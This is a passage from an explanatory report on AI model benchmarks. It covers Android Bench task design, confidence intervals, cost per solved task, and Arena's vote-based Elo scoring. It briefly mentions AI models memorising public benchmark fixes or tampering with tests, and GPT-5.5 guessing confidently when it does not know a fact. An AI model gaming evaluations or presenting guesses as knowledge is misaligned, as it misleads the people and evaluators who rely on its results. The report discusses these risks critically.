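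By September, Artificial Analysis had revised the index again, and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place with 53. That score is lower than GPT-5.5's 60 in April only because the tests had become harder. The current version uses nine tests, most of them newer than GPT-5.5. For one of them, a set of long office projects, Artificial Analysis scores other models on a scale that sets GPT-5.5 at medium effort to 1000, according to its description of its methods.

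## How much did first place on Google's Android Bench mean?

GPT-5.5 led Android Bench, Google's test of programming for Android phones, from 5 May to 8 July 2026. That was about nine weeks, longer than it led the Intelligence Index. The result was striking because Google makes both Android and Gemini, and Gemini had led the ranking until then. However, GPT-5.5 beat Gemini by only 1.6 points.

### What the models had to do

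Google created the benchmark to help developers choose a model and to encourage AI companies to make their models better at Android work. Version 1.0, the only version on which GPT-5.5 has a score, has 100 tasks. In each task, the model gets the code of a real project and a description of a problem, and writes a patch (a set of changes to the code). Automated tests then check whether the patch resolves the problem, with no partial credit.

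Most of the tasks come from pull requests, which are changes that programmers propose to a project. Google started with 38,989 from GitHub and looked for those from the previous three years that fixed a reported issue, came with tests and belonged to a popular project. Reviewers then checked that the code compiled and that the description contained enough information, and an Android specialist judged whether the task was complex enough. Google wrote the tests or a clear description for good candidates that lacked them. Harbor, the platform on which Google later published the tasks, lists 88 from GitHub and 12 that experts wrote to cover neglected areas.

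Most of the tasks are small, with a median change of 32 lines of code and a maximum of 435. Google acknowledged that it had tended to pick simpler and more focused changes than those in the original pool. A high score is therefore good evidence that a model can fix a well-described fault in an existing project, but weak evidence that it can build an app.

Google ran every model in the same harness, a simple open-source agent called mini-swe-agent. This makes the comparison between models fairer, but programmers using GPT-5.5 in Codex might have had better or worse results. The tables for version 1.0 also don't list the reasoning effort, which had changed GPT-5.5's score on the Intelligence Index by three points.

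Models could have memorised answers to Android Bench, as with SWE-Bench Pro, because the original fixes are public. Google put a marker in its task files to discourage AI companies from training on them, but the marker doesn't cover the original pull requests on GitHub. Google's staff also read records of successful runs to look for cheating. That would catch a model that tampered with a test, but a fix recalled from memory could look the same as one the model had worked out.

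### From a tie to first place

GPT-5.5's score and position changed as follows, according to Google's *Leaderboard Archive* (2026):

| Date of table | Leader | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 March | Gemini 3.1 Pro | not yet released | 72.4 |
| 7 April | Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, tied | not yet released | 72.4 |
| 5 May | GPT-5.5 | 74.0 | 72.4 |
| 18 May | GPT-5.5 | 74.0 | 72.4 |
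| 9 June | GPT-5.5 | 74.0 | 72.4 |
| 8 July | Claude Fable 5, with 84.5 | 80.2 | 73.7 |

Gemini's score stayed the same from March to June because Google added new models without re-testing the old ones. *Google updates best AI models for coding Android apps* (Schoon, 2026) reported that the April table combined late-February results with mid-March tests of OpenAI's models.

The news site 9to5Google announced "a new king in town" after the 18 May update, although GPT-5.5 had already been first for nearly two weeks with the same score. The update added several models with freely downloadable weights, and figures for running time and cost. 9to5Google's *Google just tested a bunch of new AI models* (2026) pointed out that GPT-5.5 cost more than twice as much as Gemini.

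### Was the lead real?

GPT-5.5's score of 74.0 is an average over several runs by Google, and the model may not have solved the same tasks each time. 9to5Google put the number of runs at ten in May, and Google's *Android Bench* page put it at five in July. GPT-5.5 solved an average of 1.6 more tasks per run than Gemini.

Google published a 95% confidence interval for each score. GPT-5.5's ran from 66.8 to 80.5 and Gemini's from 65.1 to 78.8, so the two intervals overlapped almost completely. As with Epoch AI's index, the overlap alone doesn't prove a tie.

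Both models attempted the same 100 tasks, and a harder set would probably have lowered both scores without changing the gap much. Comparing the two models' results on each task would be fairer.

Google published the necessary data for version 2.0, the harder test it launched in September. In the table of 11 November, Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 40.0% of its runs (interval 24.0 to 56.0), and Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, passed 20.7% (interval 8.0 to 33.3). The intervals overlap by about nine points, but Sonnet passed more runs than Haiku on ten of the 30 tasks, fewer on two and the same number on the other 18.

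Sonnet led by 19 points, with a margin of error of about 12 points based on those task-by-task differences, so it was very probably the better model. If the two had been tested on separate sets of tasks, the margin of error would have been about 20 points, and the lead would have been in doubt.

The archive has no task-by-task results for version 1.0, so nobody can do the same calculation for GPT-5.5 and Gemini from the published tables. If the two models had faced separate tasks, the intervals would imply a margin of roughly 10 points on their difference. If using the same tasks reduced the margin by as much as it did for Sonnet and Haiku, it would be roughly 6 points. A lead of 1.6 points would still be far too small to show which model was better. The margin would have to fall from 10 points to about 1.6, which could happen only if the two models had nearly identical results on almost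 every task.

To judge how much the lead meant, a tester would need to know how many runs each model passed on each task. GPT-5.5 could have got its lead by always solving two tasks that Gemini rarely solved, with equal results on the other 98. It would then definitely be better at these 100 tasks, but two tasks would be very little evidence about other Android work. If GPT-5.5 instead did better on 14 tasks and worse on 12, its lead could easily be luck.

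Anyone with a suitable computer can now collect this data, because Google has published the tasks. Running both models five times would cost about $1,100 at the rates Google recorded in July.

The benchmark is much better at separating models that are far apart, and the order was uncertain only at the top. In May, scores ranged from 2.4 for a small open-weight OpenAI model to 74.0 for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 was clearly better at these tasks than Gemini 3 Flash Preview, a cheaper Google model that scored 42.0, at least in the harness Google used.

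### What each solved task cost

Google reported the average cost of running all 100 tasks once. Dividing this by the number of tasks solved gives the cost of each success, including the money spent on failed attempts. For GPT-5.5 in the 18 May table, it is

$133.9 ÷ 74.0 = $1.81.

| Model | Score | Cost of a full run | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 74.0 | $133.9 | $1.81 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.4 | $91.7 | $1.27 |
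| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.4 | $49.0 | $0.68 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 68.7 | $124.3 | $1.81 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 67.7 | $42.6 | $0.63 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 52.7 | $8.4 | $0.16 |

GPT-5.5 cost 2.7 times as much per solved task as Gemini. It used 14% fewer tokens, according to 9to5Google's table, so the difference came from its higher price per token. It cost the same per solved task as Opus 4.7 but solved more tasks, which made it the better value of the two.

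A full run with GPT-5.5 cost $84.90 more than one with Gemini and solved 1.6 more tasks, or about $53 for each additional task. Someone who would otherwise pay a programmer for an hour's work might accept that price, but only if the 1.6-task lead was real.

A full run with GPT-5.5 also cost 46% more than one with GPT-5.4, over twice the increase that Artificial Analysis had found on its own tests. But GPT-5.5 finished the 100 tasks in 15.5 hours, down from 21.2 for GPT-5.4.

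Google advises comparing costs only between models with similar pass rates. A model that gives up early on many tasks will cost little to run without being efficient. This is a reason to treat DeepSeek's 16-cent cost with caution, but it hardly affects the comparison between GPT-5.5 and Gemini. Google also used the prices on the day of each test, and the running times include network delays.

### Why GPT-5.5's score rose after it lost the lead

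Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took first place on 8 July with 84.5. GPT-5.5 was second with 80.2, up from 74.0 a month earlier.

Lopez-Latorre (2026) announced in *Evolving how LLMs are measured for Android* that Google had changed the test. It had moved to the Harbor framework and a newer version of mini-swe-agent, and had re-run the benchmark on all models. Previously, a model wrote each command as text in a specially formatted block, and the harness searched its answer for these blocks. Models now send commands directly to a tool through the API, and Google changed the standing instructions to match.

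The effect was large for some models, although Lopez-Latorre called it "a minor shift in scoring". Gemini 3 Flash Preview rose from 42.0 to 62.5. Google didn't explain this jump. The model may often have worked out the right steps but written its commands in a form the old harness couldn't parse.

Of the 17 models in both the June and July tables, 15 gained points and none lost any. Chance alone should have lowered some scores. The median gain was 4.4 points, so GPT-5.5's 6.2-point rise mostly reflects the new conditions and isn't evidence that OpenAI had improved the model. Google may not have re-run every model, because one of the two with unchanged scores, the small open-weight Gemma 4 26B, also had exactly the same interval, running time and cost in both tables.

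GPT-5.5 was no longer first in the July re-run, but the results strengthened the case that it was better than Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its lead over Gemini grew from 1.6 to 6.5 points, slightly more than the rough 6-point margin estimated above. Gemini's costs also rose, from $47.9 in June to $87.4, while GPT-5.5's barely changed. Each additional task that GPT-5.5 solved compared with Gemini therefore cost about $8, down from $53.

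GPT-5.5 may still have gained more because the new harness's way of sending commands suited it better. GPT-5.4 gained only 1.7 points, so any such advantage did not extend to all of OpenAI's models. GPT-5.4 also became the faster of the two, with a running time of 8.4 hours against 11.4 for GPT-5.5.

Fable's lead over GPT-5.5 was also uncertain. Fable scored 4.3 points higher, but its interval (79.9 to 88.8) overlapped with GPT-5.5's (73.5 to 86.6). A similar calculation puts the margin of error on the difference at about 5 points, so Fable was probably better but not certainly. It was also slightly cheaper, at $1.58 per solved task compared with $1.72.

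GPT-5.5 soon fell further after Google added newer models in August, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. By 6 October, GPT-5.5's score of 80.2 ranked eighth on Google's *Android Bench 2.0* page, where the highest score was 91.8. One of the seven models above it had scored 87.6 for just $7.20 a run.

### The longer test that GPT-5.5 missed

The best models solved about 90% of the tasks in version 1.0, so it could no longer separate them well. Google also considered that version's small patches too narrow a test. Version 2.0, launched on 17 September, has 30 tasks that would typically take an experienced developer days or weeks. In one, the model has to move the password manager Bitwarden to a new navigation library, a change that affects 233 files. Others involve building parts of Food Vibes, a food delivery app that Google has kept private so that models can't have seen its code.

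Google now runs each model in a full coding agent, such as Codex or Claude Code, instead of using the same simple harness for all of them. This is closer to how programmers work, but the ranking no longer shows how much of a result is due to the model. Google runs each task five times. A run passes only if the app works, looks right and follows the task's rules. A separate completion rate measures how close the model came to passing.

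Models often complete most of a task and then make little further progress. When GPT-5.6 Sol had to convert an app to native Android code, it completed 84% of the job in 94 steps. It then took another 121 steps to reach 86%, and never added the statistics screen or the dark theme.

GPT-5.5 does not appear in any of the five archived tables for version 2.0. The OpenAI models in the first table were GPT-6 Astra, which led with 28.0%, and three versions of GPT-5.6. The strongest of those three, Sol, scored 19.3%.

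GPT-5.5's result on the short tasks is a poor guide to how it would have done on version 2.0. Claude Sonnet 5 came third in the July table with 76.2, four points behind GPT-5.5, but passed 6.7% of its runs on version 2.0. Both the tasks and the harness were different, so it is unclear which contributed more to the drop.

In the latest archived table, from 11 November, Claude Sonnet 5.5 leads with 40.0%, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 37.3%. OpenAI's best entry, GPT-6.1 Sol, has 29.3%. With only 30 tasks, the order of the top few is again uncertain, but the difference in cost is much clearer. Sonnet's full run cost $1,575, or about $131 per success, while GPT-6.1 Sol's cost $99.50, or about $11 per success.

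### Can Google judge its own rivals?

Google has an interest in the outcome. When it published the first table in March, eWeek's *Gemini Beats Claude, GPT in Google’s First Android AI Coding Benchmark* (2026) remarked that Gemini had, "not surprisingly", come first. Two months later Google ranked an OpenAI model above its own, which makes it hard to argue that Google designed the benchmark to make Gemini win.

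Google kept publishing results that were bad for Gemini. In June, its new Gemini 3.5 Flash came sixth with 63.7, well below the older Gemini 3.1 Pro, and cost more to run than GPT-5.5. 9to5Google concluded that Android coding was apparently not one of the model's strengths. In October, *Google says Gemini 4 Argon ranks well behind Claude and GPT-6* (Schoon, 2026) reported a similar result for a much newer model. Google may also benefit from an honest ranking, because better Android apps help its business no matter which company's model is used to write them.

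A benchmark can still favour its maker unintentionally. Google chose tasks that reflect its "opinionated standard" for building apps, which includes its own tools, such as Jetpack Compose for designing screens. If Google had trained Gemini especially well on those tools, the tasks would have helped Gemini, and GPT-5.5's lead would understate its ability on other Android code. The old harness may have held Gemini back, since a Gemini model gained the most when Google replaced that harness. The net effect of these possible biases can't be calculated from the published scores.

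Google's willingness to rank a rival first is therefore a good reason to trust that it reported the results honestly. It doesn't make the 1.6-point lead any more certain, because the sampling error on the same 100 tasks would be just as large no matter who ran them.

Version 2.0 gives Google's own technology a larger part in the scoring. Gemini 3.5 Flash compares screenshots of each finished app with reference images and checks whether the buttons and labels are real. Google found that it gave the same score every time in calibration trials covering 360 runs. This consistency doesn't rule out a bias toward related models, but any such bias was not enough to lift Google's best entry in November, Gemini 4 Carbon, above seventh place.

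## What did blind user votes say, and what is a one-point lead worth?

Arena's users choose the tasks and decide what counts as a success, as Google's staff did for Android Bench. In late April 2026, Arena users preferred Claude to GPT-5.5 on most of the site's leaderboards, although GPT-5.5 had just taken first place on the Intelligence Index by three points.

### How Arena turns votes into scores

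Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley started the site in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. It collected 4,700 valid votes in about a week, according to LMSYS's launch post, *Chatbot Arena* (2023). By September 2025 it had more than 3.5 million votes on over 400 models, according to Contrary Research, the research arm of an investment firm.

Arena's visitors choose between answers from two unnamed models. The site then reveals the names, and any later vote doesn't count towards the ranking. Arena also removes votes if an answer reveals which model wrote it or if a user's voting pattern looks arbitrary, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026).

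Arena then fits a Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical method for ranking competitors from the results of paired contests. Each AI model gets one score. If the first model's score is *d* points higher than the second's, its predicted chance of winning a vote is

*P* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

The Bradley-Terry fit finds the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. It can use all the results at once, whereas traditional Elo ratings in chess change after each game, as Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)* explains. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding 100 points to every model's score would leave the predictions the same.

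This method can compare two models that voters have never compared directly. Suppose model A beats model C in 60% of votes, and model B beats C in 55%. The formula puts A about 70 points above C and B about 35 points above C. A is therefore about 35 points above B and should beat it in about 55% of votes.

Voters often prefer longer answers with more headings, bold text and lists, even if the content is no better. Arena estimates how much these features help and adjusts for them in the scores. In simplified form, the calculation becomes

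ln[*P*/(1 − *P*)] = (ln 10/400) × *d* + *s* × (difference in style),

where the votes determine *s*, the effect of style. The adjustment covers only features that a program can count. It can't correct for a pleasant tone, and arguably it shouldn't, because tone is part of what users are judging.

The site has separate leaderboards for different uses, such as ordinary chat (Text), questions about uploaded PDFs (Document) and building websites (Code Arena WebDev). Users can also filter them by subject or occupation, according to Arena's help page. Each leaderboard has its own votes and scale, so a score of 1500 on Text doesn't mean the same as 1500 on WebDev.

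### GPT-5.5's first placings

Arena added GPT-5.5 to its Text, Code, Search, Document, Vision and Expert leaderboards on 27 April, four days after its release. According to *GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates*, the model ranked seventh on Text and ninth on WebDev that day, and outside the top five on most leaderboards. Claude Opus models led Text, Code, Vision, Document and Search. GPT-5.5's best result was second place on Search.

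GPT-5.5 placed ninth on WebDev, but that was still a clear improvement on GPT-5.4, which scored about 50 points lower. That gap predicts that voters would choose the newer model 57% of the time in a side-by-side comparison. Many users wouldn't notice the difference in a day's work, since they would still prefer the older model's answer 43% of the time.

GPT-5.5 started seventh on Arena's Text leaderboard. GPT-5.4 at high effort had been sixth on 8 April, according to the bank MUFG's *Global AI LM Rankings in April 2026* (2026). But Arena had added Claude Opus 4.7 and other models in the meantime, so GPT-5.5 could have scored higher than GPT-5.4 and still placed lower.

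In August 2025, Arena stopped adjusting its Search leaderboard for style because style affected votes differently there than in ordinary chat. If the leaderboard was still unadjusted in April, GPT-5.5 may have owed its second place there partly to the way it presented search results.

Arena tested GPT-5.5 at high effort, but the model's winning score on the Intelligence Index came from xhigh, the next level up. The votes and the score therefore don't measure exactly the same thing.

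In the first days of May, Arena added GPT-5.5 Instant to several leaderboards, and on 14 May it added GPT-5.5 at xhigh in Codex to Code Arena. Instant ranked fifth on Text for multi-turn conversations and 11th on Vision, according to TraeAI's machine-written summary of an Arena post. By mid-May, a claim that "GPT-5.5" had done well on Arena could refer to any of three entries.

### Did GPT-5.5 lead by one point in May?

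AI Updates' *AI Benchmark Report* (2026), a machine-written report dated 16 June, gives GPT-5.5 at high effort a score of 1506, one point ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 with thinking at 1505. Both were behind Claude Fable 5, which had joined Arena six days earlier. If the two scores were the same in May, GPT-5.5 would have had a one-point lead over Opus before Fable arrived.

The one-point lead is poor evidence that GPT-5.5 ever led Arena. The figures come from a third-party table, OpenLM's *Chatbot Arena +*, which uses Arena votes alongside benchmarks such as the Intelligence Index and ARC-AGI. AI Updates gave no margin of error. Arena's changelog can't confirm the lead, because it records when models joined but not how they ranked.

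Arena was also changing which votes it counted at the time. Since March, it had been turning 10% of ordinary chats with one model into battles between two. On 12 May it began counting the votes from these battles, and it planned to add the earlier votes over the following month. Arena warned that scores might shift slightly as a result.

The new votes had two biases. Users favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model the user had already been talking to. Arena added a term to its calculation for each bias. These additions could have created or erased a one-point lead without any change in what users thought of GPT-5.5.

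### What one Elo point means

Suppose that GPT-5.5 did have a one-point lead. Its expected win rate would be

*P* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−1/400)) ≈ 50.14%.

In 1,000 votes between the two models, the one with a one-point lead would win about three more than it lost. Luck alone would typically change that difference by about 32 votes.

To show that a lead isn't just luck at the usual 95% level, the margin of error on the win rate has to be smaller than the lead itself. Ignoring ties, the margin for two nearly equal models is 1.96 × 0.5/√*n*, where *n* is the number of votes between them. It falls to 0.144 percentage points, the exact size of a one-point lead, at about 460,000 votes. The same calculation for other gaps gives:

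| Gap in Elo points | Expected win rate | Direct votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.14% | 460,000 |
| 5 | 50.7% | 19,000 |
| 10 | 51.4% | 4,600 |
| 20 | 52.9% | 1,200 |
| 50 | 57.1% | 190 |

Even these numbers understate the votes needed. With 460,000 votes, a model that really was one point better would pass the test only about half the time, because luck is as likely to shrink its measured lead as to enlarge it. An 80% chance of passing would take about 950,000 votes.

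Few pairs of models can get close to that many votes. On 22 November, Arena (2026) listed 3,086,586 votes and 427 models on its Text page. Those models form 90,951 possible pairs, so each pair would have only about 34 votes if Arena had spread them evenly.

Votes against other opponents help, as in the example with models A, B and C, but not enough to settle a one-point gap. Arena's Text table for late November, reproduced in IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report by a Chinese technology news site, gives a margin of error for each score. Claude Opus 4.6 at high effort had 1503 points, plus or minus 3, from 84,109 votes. Opus 4.7 had 1501, plus or minus 4, from 64,030. If the two errors are independent, the margin on the difference is

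√(3² + 4²) = 5 points.

Their two-point gap is therefore a tie. The margin of error shrinks only with the square root of the number of votes, so each model would need more than a million votes to bring the margin on the difference down to one point. In May, GPT-5.5 had been on Arena for a few weeks at most, so its margin was almost certainly wider than Opus 4.7's after seven months.

Arena still displays such leads. It described Google's Gemini 4 Carbon as "1 point above rank 2" on its 22 November page for software and IT questions, where Gemini 4 Argon, also from Google, was second. On 7 September, Claude Fable 5 led the overall Text table with 1507 points, two more than Opus 4.6, and IT之家 treated the gap as within the margin of error. GPT-5.5's 1.6-point lead over Gemini on Android Bench in May had the same weakness, although Android Bench points and Arena points measure different things.

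Ranks can also make small differences look large. In late November, only 26 points separated first place from tenth on Text, so voters would prefer the leader to the tenth-placed model about 54% of the time. On WebDev the gap was 77 points, which gives the leader a win rate of about 61%. If the gaps were similar in April, GPT-5.5's seventh place on Text is a poor guide to how far behind it was, but its ninth place on WebDev probably reflects a difference that users could see.

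### Why voters and benchmarks disagreed

*GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates* described benchmarks as a test of what a model can do and votes as a sign of how it feels to use. This distinction fits what many reviewers said about GPT-5.5, but the disagreement also had other causes.

Arena users mostly ask easier questions than those in the Intelligence Index. When Arena created its Expert leaderboard in November 2025, only 5.5% of prompts were difficult and specific enough to qualify. If Shumer was right that GPT-5.5's extra ability showed mainly on hard problems, most Arena prompts were unlikely to reveal it.

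Another Arena post, summarised by TraeAI, provides some evidence for this. GPT-5.5 at high effort did exceptionally well on expert prompts and mathematics, while Opus 4.7 was the strongest model in nearly every major category. Gemini 3.1 Pro led in creative writing but was behind both of them overall. The summary is machine-written and gives few figures, so it can't show how much of the gap came from the choice of prompts.

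Voters' taste was probably another reason. In MUFG's list from early April, GPT-5.2 Chat, an older model for everyday conversation, was eighth on Text, and GPT-5.4 at its ordinary setting was 16th. GPT-5.4 scored higher on most benchmarks, but voters seem to have preferred talking to the older model.

GPT-5.5 may also have lost votes because it takes requests literally. Arena visitors can type a single line and immediately see which model guessed what they left out. A programmer using Codex can compensate by writing a more detailed request, but a visitor comparing two answers has no reason to.

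Literalness would matter even more on WebDev, where people ask for a website and vote on the result. Shumer and Every had both rated Opus higher for design. Voters can easily see whether a page looks good and its buttons work, but they are less likely to notice if one model's code is easier to maintain.

Voters also miss factual errors, but that doesn't explain why GPT-5.5 ranked below Claude. GPT-5.5 was more likely than Opus 4.7 to guess when it didn't know a fact, and a voter who can't check the answer will probably prefer a confident guess to an admission of ignorance, so this should have helped GPT-5.5 on Arena. But a voter who can't follow a difficult proof won't give a model much credit for getting it right, and that would have hurt GPT-5.5 where it was strongest.

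Votes on chat answers also don't cover long tasks. To address this, Arena introduced Agent Arena on 4 June, which tracks signals from people using models for longer work, such as whether they download the files a model makes, express disapproval or ask it to try again. Arena added GPT-5.5 at xhigh a week later but didn't add Opus 4.7 with thinking until 6 July, so the leaderboard came too late to compare the two models at launch.

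### Can companies tailor a model to the voters?

Companies can optimise for Arena's voters, even though nobody can memorise the answers to its prompts in advance. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, researchers from Cohere Labs, AI2, Princeton, Stanford and other institutions objected that a few large companies could test many versions of a model privately on Arena and reveal only the best result. By their count, Meta tested 27 versions before it released its Llama 4 models in April 2025 (discussed in Willison, 2025, *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*).

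Private testing can raise a score in two ways, one of which is luck. Suppose a company tests 27 equally good versions of a model, and each score has a margin of error of plus or minus 10 points. The highest score will be about 10 points too high on average by luck alone, which is ten times the lead attributed to GPT-5.5.

The other is tailoring. The versions may really differ in how much voters like them, and the company can pick the most popular one. Its score will then be accurate, but another version may get more facts right or write better code.

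Arena replied that any company could test models before release, that this helped developers learn what users preferred, and that it published scores only for models the companies then released. Limiting publication to released models prevents a company from advertising the score of a version that nobody can use. But a company can still release whichever version scored highest, so the published score could still reflect luck or tailoring.

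Meta had already submitted a version of Llama 4 to Arena that was customised to appeal to voters, which could mislead people because it released a different version for download. Willison quoted Arena's statement that Meta should have made the customisation clearer, and Arena updated its policy.

In September 2025, Arena began marking the score of any model it had tested anonymously as "preliminary" until the model had collected enough votes after its release. These votes gradually remove the effect of luck, but not the effect of tailoring a model to voters, because the new voters have much the same tastes as the old ones.

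None of this shows that OpenAI gained an unfair advantage with GPT-5.5. The paper came out a year before the model, and seventh place would be a poor result if OpenAI had tried to please voters. The criticism is a better reason to be careful with Claude's lead, although there is no evidence that Anthropic gained it unfairly either.

### After newer models joined

Arena added Claude Opus 4.8 to Text on 6 June, Fable 5 on 10 June and GPT-5.6 Sol on 31 July. Adding stronger models lowers an older model's rank without necessarily changing how it compares with its earlier rivals. GPT-5.5's fall is therefore more informative when compared with the rankings of models from the same spring, which faced the same new competition.

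Those rivals kept their positions better than GPT-5.5 did. By 30 November, GPT-5.5 was outside the top ten on the Text leaderboard, while Opus 4.6 was seventh and Opus 4.7 tenth. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is older than GPT-5.5, was still 20th in October, according to HelloGitHub's *October 2026 LM Ranking* (2026). In Arena's software and IT category on 22 November, Opus 4.7 was fifth with 1540 points, and GPT-5.5 was outside the top 15.

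OpenAI's newer models also did poorly on Text. GPT-6 Astra had shared first place on the Intelligence Index in September, but it ranked 15th in the software category, 13 points below Opus 4.7. No OpenAI model was in the overall top ten at the end of November.

Anthropic's Opus 4.8 had a similar mismatch. It took first place on the Intelligence Index from GPT-5.5 in May, but in late November, at high effort, it ranked 30th on Text with 1482 points, 19 fewer than the older Opus 4.7. That gap is too large to put down to chance, even if the margin on Opus 4.8's score was as wide as 10 points. Votes and benchmarks could therefore disagree about two models from the same company, so GPT-5.5's low placing on Text need not reflect a problem specific to OpenAI.

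The WebDev leaderboard changed much more. By 30 November, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were both outside the top ten, and four of OpenAI's newer models were in it. The highest of them, GPT-6 Astra, was sixth with 1764 points, behind Claude Fable 5.2 with 1822. Voters apparently saw seven months of progress more easily in a working website than in an ordinary chat answer.
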